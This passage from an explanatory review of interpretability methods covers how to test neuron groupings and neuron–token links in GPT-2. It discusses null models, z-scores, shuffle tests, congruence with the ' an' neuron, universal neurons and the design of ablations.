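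Another useful check is whether the pipeline can find groups when they exist. In *Module identification in bipartite and directed networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral tested methods on artificial data with known groups. Translated into neurons and tokens, the data had four groups of 32 neurons, and 128 tokens that were each linked to 14 neurons. Each token drew each of its neurons from its home group with probability p, and otherwise from all the neurons with equal chance. Methods that kept the number of tokens each pair of neurons shared began to detect the groups at a p of about 0.35 and recovered them almost perfectly from 0.5. A projection that recorded only whether two neurons shared any token did worse throughout, and adding tokens made it worse still, because eventually every pair shared one.

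Some of the loss from projection is avoidable, because modularity can be defined on the original two-part graph. *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (2007) gives one such definition. Guimerà and colleagues gave another, and showed that it produces the same partition as a weighted projection if every token has the same number of neurons. The two partitions can differ when some tokens have far more neurons than others.

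### Correcting for popular neurons

Some neurons matter on a large share of all text, so two of them will often matter on the same prompt even if they are unrelated. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, which grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model than any GPT-2. For each of about ten million prompts, they picked the five most influential neurons in each layer, then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared on the same prompt. They converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies.

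A simple version of the calculation assumes that each neuron's prompts are a random draw. If there are N prompts and the neurons appear on a and b of them, the number they share has

mean = ab / N

variance = ab(N − a)(N − b) / (N²(N − 1))

and z is the observed number minus the mean, divided by the square root of the variance.

| Prompts | First neuron | Second neuron | Shared, expected | Shared, observed | Observed ÷ expected | z |
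|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 1.025 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 20 | 60 | 3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,050,000 | 1.025 | 64.5 |

The first pair of neurons has a link 34 times as strong as the second pair's by raw count, but the second pair has the higher z-score. Shilov and colleagues kept a link only if its z-score was at least 8, so only the second pair's link would pass.

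A single coincidence can produce a high z-score. In the third row, two neurons that each appear on ten prompts and share only one of them get a z-score of 9.9. Shilov and colleagues therefore also required at least five shared prompts.

In the fourth row, the neurons are as popular as those in the first and the excess is still 2.5%, but there are a thousand times as many prompts, so the z-score is about 32 times as high. A z-score measures how sure one can be that two neurons share more prompts than chance predicts, so even a tiny excess gives a high z-score if there are enough prompts. Any small bias in the data, such as a mixture of mathematical and ordinary prose, can produce an excess of that size. It therefore helps to set a minimum for the ratio of observed to expected shared prompts, as well as for the z-score. To deal with the most popular neurons separately, Shilov and colleagues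 labelled a neuron "always on" if it was among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the 17 such neurons from the groups.

The simple formula also assumes that every prompt (or token) has about the same number of neurons. That holds for Shilov and colleagues, who took five per layer every time. It may fail badly for a graph like Helm-Burger's, where the number of neurons per token depends on a score cutoff. Suppose half of the 10,000 items have 10 neurons each and the other half have 190. Two neurons that appear on 500 and 400 items will then overlap mostly on the items that have 190, and the expected overlap rises from 20 to about 36. This makes an observed overlap of 60 much less remarkable, and its z-score falls by roughly half. Catalano and Mantegna found the same pattern in data on genomes, trade and recipes. The simple formula gave nearly the right spread, but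 uneven numbers of links on the other side of the network shifted the mean.

### Labels that would suit any group

Helm-Burger labels finished groups by summed links, which yields a list of top tokens for any group, even a random one. Suppose a group consists of 100 neurons picked at random from the random layer described above. Each token has 50 neurons in the layer, so on average 0.8 of them will fall into the group. But about nine of the 1,200 tokens will have four or more neurons in the group by chance, at least five times the average, and those nine would look like a reasonable label. If all the tokens come from factual prompts, a few of the nine may well be cities or years, and a reader will see a theme in a random group.

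Two ways of shuffling the data test different things. To test whether the labels are unusually strong, one can divide a layer's neurons into random groups of the same sizes as the real ones, label them in the same way, and compare the strength of their top tokens with that of the real groups. To test whether the tokens on a list belong together, one can keep the graph fixed and swap the names of tokens that are about equally common. If the tokens do belong together, a measure of their similarity, such as the cosine similarity of their vectors, should be higher for the real lists than for the shuffled ones. This is better than judging the lists by eye, because a person who knows which lists are real will find themes in those more easily.

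A further check is to form the groups and pick their labels on half of the prompts, then measure the strength of those labels on the other half. In the random layer, where new prompts would mean a new random draw, the nine lucky tokens would fall back to an average of 0.8 neurons each. Prompts from the same template should stay in the same half, because "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" is hardly new data if "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is in the other half. Helm-Burger's data would also have been hard to split, because many of the tokens may have been the answer to only one or two of his 1,200 facts. Another option is to hold out whole tokens. If a group formed on Paris, Rome and Madrid also matters for Vienna, it has something to do with cities.

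Shilov and colleagues found their groups on one set of ten million prompts and tested them on a second set of the same size. This guards against groups that appeared by chance in the first set, but not against bias present in both sets, such as a neuron that is always on.

### Tokens with similar vectors

The tokens "1970" and "1971" have similar unembedding vectors, and so do " on" and " On". A neuron that raises the logit of one token in such a pair will usually raise the other's too, even if the neuron's output weights are random. For example, if two tokens' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, about 37% of the random neurons in the top 1% for raising the first token's logit are also in the top 1% for the second. For unrelated tokens, the figure would be 1%. Clustering random neurons by the tokens they promote would therefore produce convincing groups of years and prepositions.

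Rewiring does not expose this problem because it also breaks up the similarity between tokens. The real graph will score well above its rewired versions, and exchanging token names will also give a significant result. A suitable null model keeps the real token vectors and replaces the neurons' output weights with random vectors of the same length. If the random neurons form equally tidy groups, the tidiness comes from the vocabulary. One can also merge near-identical tokens before building the graph, so that four forms of "on" count once.

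The same thing happens with prompts. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" put the model into similar states, so the same neurons will tend to matter for both. These neurons may still have a real function, perhaps even the one the group's label describes. But finding them in one group adds little to what could be predicted from the similarity of the prompts.

### Shuffled weights in image networks

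Helm-Burger had hoped to copy the method of *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), in which Filan, Casper and colleagues compared the clustering of each network with that of shuffled versions of the same network. They worked on image classifiers and set the strength of the link between two neurons in neighbouring layers to the absolute value of the weight between them. They divided each network into 12 groups by spectral clustering and computed the n-cut, which is lower for a cleaner division. Then they shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered again, and repeated this 50 times (100 times for the large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs).

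| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pruned | 8.880 | 9.183 ± 0.031 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, dropout, pruned | 8.350 | 9.247 ± 0.039 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.063 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| Random labels, not learned, pruned | 9.336 | 9.326 ± 0.046 | 0 of 10 |
| Random labels, memorised, pruned | 8.746 | 9.154 ± 0.035 | 10 of 10 |
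| VGG-16, photographs | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 1 of 1 |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 0 of 1 (beat 99 of 100) |

Pruning removes the weakest weights, in this case 90% of them. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero.

Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut of the trained networks in the table, but its shuffled versions score almost as low, so most of its apparent structure comes from an architecture built in separate branches. The digit networks with dropout have a much higher n-cut, but it is about 23 standard deviations below that of their shuffled versions. Their groups are therefore more than chance, though the effect is modest and the groups are far from separate modules. Dividing the n-cut by the 12 groups shows that an average of 70% of a group's link weight leads out of the group, compared with 77%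 after shuffling.

Pruning leaves many weights at zero, and the pattern of zeros might have explained the result. Filan and colleagues therefore also shuffled only the nonzero weights, and the trained networks still had lower n-cuts than the shuffled ones.

The researchers also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles. But when the task was made small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles, about as clearly as the networks trained without dropout on real digits. A network can therefore pass a shuffle test when it has only memorised arbitrary labels, so the test can show that training organised the weights but not that a group does anything a person could name.

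### Resolution, random seeds and agreement

Every clustering method has a setting that controls the size of the groups. Filan and colleagues varied the number of groups when they repeated the digit and clothing experiments on 40 pruned networks, with 320 shuffles each. The number of networks that scored better than all their shuffles was 37 with 4 groups, 40 with 7 groups, and 39 with 10 groups. With 2 groups, none did, so someone who tried only that setting would have concluded that the networks had no structure.

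Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, with an objective called the Constant Potts Model. It looks for the partition that maximises

Σ [ W_c − γ × n_c(n_c − 1) / 2 ]

where W_c is the total link weight inside group c, n_c is the number of neurons in it and γ is the resolution. A group adds to the total only if its average link weight, over all pairs of members, exceeds γ. Since the links are z-scores, γ acts as a minimum for the average z-score inside a group. At a low γ, neurons for "1970" and neurons for "London" might end up in one large group for facts, and at a high γ each might split into several pieces. The data alone doesn't determine which is right.

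Shilov and colleagues used six values of γ from 32 to 1,024, because they thought no single value would suit every mechanism, and pooled the resulting groups. They report that the results were sensitive both to γ and to the data used to build the graph. Pooling makes it possible to find mechanisms of any size, but it also produces more candidates, including spurious ones, so it makes sense only if a strict test follows. They later used shuffled groups as a baseline in their causal tests. Without a strict test, it is better to keep only the groups that survive a moderate change in γ.

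The random seed of the algorithm matters too, as the Louvain example in the previous section showed. To say how far two partitions agree one needs an index, and a report should state which, because they differ a lot. The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of nodes. Write T for the number of pairs that both partitions put together, E for the number expected by chance and M for the average number of pairs that the two partitions put together separately. Then

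ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Take ABC/DEF and AB/CD/EF. The first puts 6 of the 15 possible pairs together and the second puts 3 together, and they share two pairs, AB and EF. So E is 6 × 3/15 = 1.2, M is 4.5 and the index is 0.8/3.3, or 0.24. Guimerà and colleagues used normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing a node's group in one partition reveals about its group in the other. For the same two partitions it gives 0.52. It does not subtract chance agreement, so it can flatter partitions with many small groups.

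A high index shows that the algorithm finds the same groups each time it runs on the same data. Neurons that are always on, or tokens with similar vectors, can make a spurious group perfectly stable. Finding the same group across clustering seeds is also a much weaker result than finding it in a model trained again from another random start.

### The communication map of GPT-2's attention heads

Nobody appears to have published all of these checks for token-based groups of neurons in GPT-2. The closest work on the same model concerns its attention heads, the units that make up its attention steps. GPT-2 Small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well each head's output lines up with what each later head reads. For a writing matrix W and a reading matrix R, the score is

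C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A head can read another's output in three ways (through its queries, keys or values), which gives 28,512 candidate links.

The choice of null model made a large difference. Wang first compared each score with the score expected from a random rotation of the matrices. 47% of the candidates were at least two standard deviations above chance, which shows little more than that trained weights aren't random. He therefore compared each pair with other pairs of the same kind and the same number of layers apart, using medians so that a few very strong links would not distort the baseline. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 1,051 links remained.

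These links connect 133 of the 144 heads into one network. Louvain divided it into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a modularity of 0.283. That is only slightly above the value of about 0.27 that the formula for random graphs predicts for a network of this size, with 717 linked pairs. The comparison is rough because Wang's links have weights and heads in the same layer can't link. Comparing his graph with rewired versions of it would be a better test. Over ten random seeds, nine partitions had five communities and one had six. The adjusted Rand index between the first partition and the others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. Running the same ten seeds on rewired graphs would show how much of that agreement to expect by chance.

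The better evidence comes from outside the graph. Some GPT-2 heads perform induction, which means they copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Wang used the heads' behaviour to identify the five strongest, and all five fell into the same community for every seed. Five heads picked at random from the 133 would all land in one community about once in 440 tries. However, the five induction heads are all in layers 5 to 7, so drawing the random heads from those layers would be fairer.

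Wang then replaced the outputs of that 30-head community with their averages. This destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads per layer. Removing the five known induction heads alone destroyed only 60.8%, so the community included other heads that mattered. The comparison with random sets was essential because in GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size, removing the corresponding community destroyed all of the copying ability, but removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1%.

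Wang ablated only this community, because he already knew what it should do. The same algorithm found the other four from the same links, but the map doesn't show what they compute, or whether they compute anything as groups.

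## Linking a neuron to a token through its output weights

Clustering links a neuron to a token indirectly, through the prompts on which the neuron seems to matter. A neuron's output weights give a more direct link, because they determine which logits the neuron raises or lowers when it is active. A researcher can compare one neuron's output weights with one token's vector, without any graph or partition. The best-known example in GPT-2 is a neuron for the word "an", which Miller and Neo (2023) found in GPT-2 Large and describe in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*.

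### The apple tree and the lemon tree

Miller and Neo wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between " a" and " an", since the choice depends on a word the model has not yet produced. They gave up on GPT-2 Small because they could not find a prompt that made " an" its top prediction. The prompt that worked on GPT-2 Large begins with a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. For comparison, they changed "apple" to "lemon", which made the model prefer " a".

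They first used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. On the apple prompt, the first 30 layers moved the prediction towards " a", and the MLP of layer 31 moved it sharply towards " an".

Next they ran the lemon prompt and replaced one layer's activation at a time with its activation from the apple prompt. Write D for the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". The score for each replacement is

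recovery = (D_patched − D_lemon) / (D_apple − D_lemon)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full difference. MLP layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does, so the analysis focused on layer 31. Its 5,120 neurons do not feed into one another, so they can be patched one by one. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference, while patching the whole layer recovered 49%. The other 5,119 neurons therefore had a net effect of about zero, although some may have had large effects that cancelled out.

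Patching in this one activation moves the model halfway from the lemon prompt to the apple prompt. This does not show that GPT-2 needs the neuron on the apple prompt, because Miller and Neo describe no run with the neuron removed. The result also comes from a single pair of prompts. When a reader asked whether they had picked " a" and " an" after trying many similar tasks, Miller and Neo replied that it was the first thing they investigated. They added that they had examined the neuron in other ways because patching could only show its importance on this prompt.

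One of those ways was to run the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text, group the positions by the neuron's activation, and calculate how often " an" was the top prediction in each group. The share rose somewhat noisily with the activation until it reached 100%. The model ranked " an" first at only about 1,500 positions, roughly 0.015% of the dataset, so the link is far stronger than chance would produce.

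However, this check starts from the neuron's activations, so it doesn't tell us how many of the 1,500 predictions of " an" came with the neuron active. A neuron could be active only when the model predicts " an" and still be inactive for most of those predictions. The model also predicts " an" much too rarely, since the token occurred about 12,000 times in the data.

### A small congruence calculation

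For the other check, Miller and Neo took the dot product of the neuron's output weights with token vectors, a measure they named congruence. It was far higher for " an" than for most other tokens. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so the neuron in effect adds the vector for " an" to the residual stream. The patching result alone would also have been consistent with a neuron that lowers the logit for " a" or activates another neuron in a later layer.

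Suppose the residual stream had three numbers, the neuron's output weights were (2, −1, −1), its activation was 2, and the final normalisation divided everything by 10. If we treat the divisor as fixed, the neuron would change each token's logit by its congruence with that token times 2/10.

| Token | Token vector | Congruence | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| " an" | (2, 0, −1) | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | +1.0 |
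| " An" | (1, 0, −1) | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | +0.6 |
| " a" | (1, 1, −1) | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 | +0.4 |
| " the" | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 − 1 + 0 = −3 | −0.6 |

The neuron raises the logit of " an" by 1.0 and that of " a" by 0.4, so the odds of " an" against " a" grow by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. The neuron's effect on a token's probability therefore depends on how the token's congruence compares with that of its competitors. If the neuron had the same congruence with every token, it would change no probabilities.

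A neuron's effect on a token's logit depends as much on its activation as on its weights. A second neuron with a congruence of only 2 with " an" and an activation of 6 would raise the logit of " an" by 1.2, more than the first neuron does. A reader of the post pointed this out, and the authors agreed.

### Pairs that are each other's best match

Several other neurons in GPT-2 Large also had fairly high congruence with " an", though well below neuron 892. To see whether some other token depended on just one neuron, Miller and Neo ranked tokens by the gap in congruence between each token's most congruent neuron and the second. This led them to neuron 1921 in layer 28 and the token " though".

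The neuron's activation was a poor guide to when the model predicts " though", because the neuron also promotes " however". The test counted a failure whenever the neuron was active and " however" was the model's top prediction. This explanation came from the neuron's strongest examples in Neuroscope, an online collection of the texts that most activate each neuron.

They then looked for neurons and tokens that were each other's best match. For neuron n and token t, with congruence c(n, t), the score of such a pair is

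score = [c(n, t) − c(n, next-best token)] × [c(n, t) − c(next-best neuron, t)]

The invented numbers below show how the two searches can disagree.

| Neuron | " an" | " though" | " however" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The first search ranks " though" above " an", because neuron B leads the next neuron by 7 on " though", while neuron A leads by only 6 on " an". The second search multiplies each lead by the gap between the neuron's two best tokens. This gives 7 × 1 = 7 for B and " though" and 6 × 7 = 42 for A and " an", so the ambiguous neuron B stays in the results but ranks well below A. Neuron C has no partner in the second search. Neither does " however", which B strongly promotes, because B promotes " though" even more.

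In GPT-2 Large, the pair with the highest score was neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i". For each of the top five pairs, the token became the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose. One of the five paired "an", without a leading space, with a neuron other than 892.

A neuron and a token being each other's best match is weak evidence on its own. GPT-2 Large has 184,320 neurons and 50,257 tokens. If all their congruences were independent random numbers, each congruence would have one chance in 234,576 of being the largest for both its neuron and its token, and about 39,500 pairs would match. Stronger evidence comes from how far the best match leads the second best. With random numbers, a token's best neuron would typically lead the second by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so the score could be compared with a baseline from random output weights. The five pairs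 are the most favourable in the model, so little can be inferred from them about the pair in 5,000th place. Because there are fewer tokens than neurons, at least 73% of the neurons cannot have a partner.

### Tokens that match many neurons

When Miller and Neo listed the most congruent neuron for every token, some odd tokens had very high values. These tokens all seemed to belong to one neuron in the last layer, but they were also near the top of the lists for many other neurons. Miller and Neo tentatively attributed this to hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours of many others.

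Part of the effect may come from the length of the token vectors. If one vector is twice as long as another in the same direction, its congruence with every neuron is twice as large, whether positive or negative, so its token will appear at the top of many lists and at the bottom of many others. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) address a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They exclude "glitch tokens", which appeared rarely in training and have vectors of extreme length, because the search would otherwise keep finding them.

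Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found that when a language model compares the context vector with token vectors to predict the next token, the hubs are frequent tokens, which are often sensible guesses. They found nuisance hubs in other comparisons. The model doesn't choose tokens by comparing a neuron's weights with token vectors, so the hubs in that comparison may be a nuisance too. A simple precaution is to express each congruence in standard deviations from the token's average over all neurons, so that a token that scores high with every neuron no longer stands out.

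### Objections to the " an" neuron

A reader asked why Miller and Neo used the dot product rather than cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. The reader argued that the length of a neuron's output weights can be misleading, because a network can double the input weights and halve the output weights. Miller and Neo answered that the dot product measures the effect on the logit. If two neurons' output weights point in the same direction but one neuron's are 100 times as long, that neuron has 100 times the effect.

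That answer holds if both neurons have the same activation. With ReLU, an activation function that sets negative inputs to zero, the reader's rescaling would halve the congruence without changing what the neuron does, as long as the bias doubled too. With GPT-2's GELU, the rescaling changes the neuron's contribution, but only slightly for large inputs. For an input of 3, the original neuron's activation is 2.996, and the rescaled neuron contributes as much as the original would with an activation of 3.000. So neither measure is right by itself. Multiplying the congruence by the neuron's activation on the prompts being studied avoids the problem, but requires running the model.

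The same reader was puzzled that layer 31 seemed to add about 1.5 to the logit difference while the neuron contributed only about 0.4, but these figures weren't comparable, since one graph showed logits and the other showed the share recovered. However, the logit lens suggested that layer 31 accounted for almost all of the logit difference, yet patching the layer recovered only 49%. Miller and Neo weren't sure why, and suggested that the MLP of layer 33 might push back towards " a" on the lemon prompt. Another possible reason is that the logit lens measures everything a layer adds on one prompt, while patching measures only what differs between the two prompts. If layer 31 also adds some " an" on the lemon prompt, the lens will show a larger contribution than patching does.

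Another reader asked what feeds into such neurons. Miller and Neo had compared the residual stream with neuron 892's input weights after every layer. The match began to grow around layer 16, with no single layer mainly responsible, and then jumped after layer 31. The neuron is in layer 31, so they attributed the jump almost entirely to its own output. It adds much the same direction to the residual stream as it detects there, and they concluded it is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron.

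If so, earlier components largely determine the choice between " a" and " an", and neuron 892 amplifies the result. Some of those components must be attention heads, because an MLP cannot bring in the word "apple" from an earlier position. Patching would give a high score whether or not earlier components largely determine the choice.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) looked for this kind of boosting in 12 newer models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo, by measuring the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output weights. Neurons that strengthen what they detect dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended to have neurons that weaken it. A boosting neuron in layer 31 of 36 would go against that trend, but they did not test GPT-2.

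### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared output weights with the whole vocabulary in their retrained GPT-2 models, and their method allows for neurons like the one for " though" and " however". They took the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and every token's vector, then summarised the shape of the resulting distribution. Three kinds of neuron stood out:

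- *Prediction neurons* raise the logits of a related set of tokens and barely affect the rest, like the neuron for years from 1700 to 2050.
- *Suppression neurons* lower the logits of such a set. One of them lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- *Partition neurons* divide the vocabulary in two, for instance by raising tokens that start with a space and lowering those that don't.

The main tool is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the values after one subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power gives great weight to rare extreme values, so kurtosis is high when a neuron affects a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all. Skew, the average third power, shows whether the extreme values are positive or negative. Simplified neurons in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give these figures:

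| Effect on the vocabulary | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on 100 tokens, 0 on the rest (prediction) | 0.002 | 22 | 501 |
| −1 on 100 tokens, 0 on the rest (suppression) | 0.002 | −22 | 501 |
| +1 on half, −1 on the other half (partition) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

The first two kinds of neuron have high kurtosis and differ in skew, while the third has high variance. In GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about halfway through the network, until suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was nearly the same in all five retrained copies. It also appeared in five Pythia models, which use separate vectors for input and output, so it does not depend on GPT-2's use of the same vectors for both.

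Avrahamy and colleagues checked whether high kurtosis identifies neurons with a single clear meaning. They took neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

But kurtosis can mislead, because a neuron that affected only one token would have a kurtosis of about 50,000 even if that token was an odd one with an unusually long vector. Gurnee and colleagues removed the effect of length by using cosine similarity. Neither measure shows that the tokens in the tail belong together, so the labels still need the checks described in the previous section.

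### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues also used their five retrained copies of each model to test whether a neuron in one training run has a counterpart in the others. Over 100 million tokens of text, they correlated the activations of each neuron in the first copy with those of every neuron in the other four, and kept the highest correlation in each of those four.

The highest of nearly 100,000 correlations will often look impressive, so they needed a baseline. They replaced the neurons of a layer with random mixtures of those neurons, which amounts to an approximate rotation of the layer. The mixtures draw on the same activations, but no individual neuron survives. If training spread the same information over the neurons in an arbitrary way each time, real neurons would match no better than these mixtures. The score is

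excess = average over the four copies of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a mixture)

A neuron whose best matches average 0.85 against neurons and 0.25 against mixtures has an excess of 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only about 1% of neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 4% in GPT-2 Small met this threshold. Universal neurons tend to be inactive most of the time and occasionally fire strongly. Nearly all the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

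If a neuron recurs across the five copies, its firing pattern isn't an accident of one starting point. It is also less likely to be a chance find from a search through many thousands of neurons. Recurrence doesn't rule out a bias in the training text or the vocabulary, because all five copies shared both. The correlations only measure when neurons fire, so two matching neurons could affect the output differently.

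Failing the test is harder to interpret, because each copy might divide the same job among its neurons differently. A group could then recur even though none of its individual neurons did. Neuron 892 is untested because Gurnee and colleagues used only the Small and Medium sizes of GPT-2. The closest comparison is a group of six neurons that Shilov and colleagues linked to "an" in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons appear early in training, and that setting them to zero changes the model's predictions, while setting all the other neurons to zero changes them very little. If the others are the great majority, as they were for Gurnee and colleagues, the second result is surprising and worth replicating. Zeroing universal neurons had the largest effect in the first layer. Many of the universal neurons there respond to the current token, so this effect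 is probably better evidence about how the model processes its input than about how it selects the next token.

### Reading more than one token from a neuron

More recent methods try to recover several meanings from one neuron's weights. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) approximated each neuron's input weights in GPT-2 Small by a plain sum of token vectors, adding a token only if it improved the match. For more than 80% of first-layer neurons, the sum reached a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the neuron's weights, though it sometimes also included vectors from attention heads. The sum for one neuron, with a similarity of 0.69, consisted largely of first names such as "Chris" and "Kevin".

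The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If token vectors pointed in independent random directions, the sum of the 40 token vectors closest to any random direction would have a similarity of about 0.6 with it. Real token vectors are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a score of 0.5 should be compared with scores from random weights. Better evidence comes from the website Neuronpedia, where a separate description also identifies this as a neuron for first names.

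The method of Avrahamy and colleagues, called ROTATE, needs no text at all. It starts from a neuron's weight vector w and rotates it into a new vector v that minimises

loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's logits) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favors a vector that strongly affects only a few tokens, the second keeps the vector close to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then masks the tokens it has found and repeats the search, 50 times in the experiments. Each resulting vector is called a "channel" and is meant to capture one of the neuron's meanings. A researcher would not have to choose a single token as the partner of the neuron for " though" and " however".

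The test of each channel used 80 texts written by a language model, 40 that fitted the channel's description and 40 that did not. The description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fitted. Pass rates were 46–71%, depending on the model and layer, against 17–25% for random descriptions. A simpler method, which repeatedly lists the top tokens of a neuron's weights and masks them, did no better than chance in Gemma-2-2B. That result concerns input weights, so it doesn't refute congruence, but it is a reason to avoid labelling a neuron by its top-ranked tokens.

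Removing one channel from a neuron's output weights made that channel's tokens 87–90% rarer when the model put the remaining vector into words, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common. The channels are therefore separate parts of the weight vector. This experiment does not measure whether the model's predictions on ordinary text change in the same way.

The tokens a unit promotes or suppresses often include unrelated ones, so *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a language model to describe the list and allows it to ignore tokens that do not form a coherent set. Ignoring tokens makes the descriptions more readable, but it could also let the model produce a tidy description of a random list.

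### When the neuron fires and what happens afterwards

A neuron's output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream, but not when. Knittel and colleagues found a neuron in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small whose output weights resemble the vector for "to". Setting its output to zero lowered the logit of "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening", although "to" is a natural next word after both. One could not predict this difference from the output weights alone.

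*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a more extreme example, a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights closely match "again". OLMo's neurons have two sets of input weights, and a neuron's output depends on the product of the two signals, so it can add its output vector or subtract it. From the weights, the researchers expected the two signals to have the same sign and the neuron to usually promote "again". On real text, 67.7% of its activations had a combination of signs that pushes against "again". The cases where it clearly supported "again", such as after "once", came from a combination that occurred only 17.34% of the time. GPT-2's neurons have a single set of input weights and their activations can hardly go below zero, so their effect rarely changes sign, but they too can fire when nobody would expect it from their output weights.

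Miller and Neo note that a later layer may cancel a neuron's effect by adding the opposite direction. Attention heads or several less congruent neurons may predict the token instead. Some neurons also act mainly through the final normalisation, which congruence does not capture.

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) measured how much the direct link to tokens helps identify the component that matters. They studied features, which are directions that a second network learns from the model's activations, rather than neurons. Two features promoted tokens related to "green" and were active on a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second did matter when the question asked for green's hex code, the number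 that represents the colour on web pages.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer, and they asked a language model to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing averages 0.5. The score was 0.457 with only the texts that most activated each feature, 0.446 with the tokens each feature promotes added, and 0.381 with its connections to later features added instead. The promoted tokens barely helped to identify the feature with a causal effect, though ten groups is a small sample and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

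## Designing an ablation that can tell a mechanism from a correlate

The output weights and activity of neuron 892 suggest that GPT-2 Large uses it to predict " an", but only an ablation can show whether the prediction depends on it. An ablation can also mislead, either by doing damage unrelated to the neuron's role or by missing a real role when the rest of the model makes up for the loss. Experimenters can limit these errors through choices they should make before looking at the results.

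### Where to intervene

The place to intervene is the neuron's activation, after GELU and before the output weights. Replacing an activation a with a value c changes the layer's output by

(c − a) × w_out

Disturbing the layer's output directly, as Helm-Burger may have done in 2022, does not test any particular neurons. An easy way to check the ablation code is to ablate one neuron and compare the change in the layer's output with the formula. Balogh (2026) made a similar check in *Darkness Visible*, a preprint on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. He split the layer's output into the contributions of four sets of neurons and confirmed that they added up to the original, with no entry off by more than 0.00006.

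The result of an ablation also depends on the position in the text where it is applied. After "The year after 1969 is", the model makes its prediction at "is". Ablating a neuron only at that position measures its contribution there, but misses indirect effects that begin at earlier positions, such as "1969". Ablating it at every position includes both kinds of effect but doesn't separate them. Huang and colleagues chose the position based on the function they expected, intervening at the word for the concept in some tasks and at the last token in others. Without such an expectation, it is best to run both versions. For neurons in the last layer, both versions give the same prediction at the final position, because no later attention step can carry information there from earlier positions.

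### The replacement value

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) points out that ablation can harm a model in two ways. It removes the information the neuron supplied, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also put the model into a state that rarely or never occurs in normal use, and this off-distribution damage can occur even if the neuron has no role in the task.

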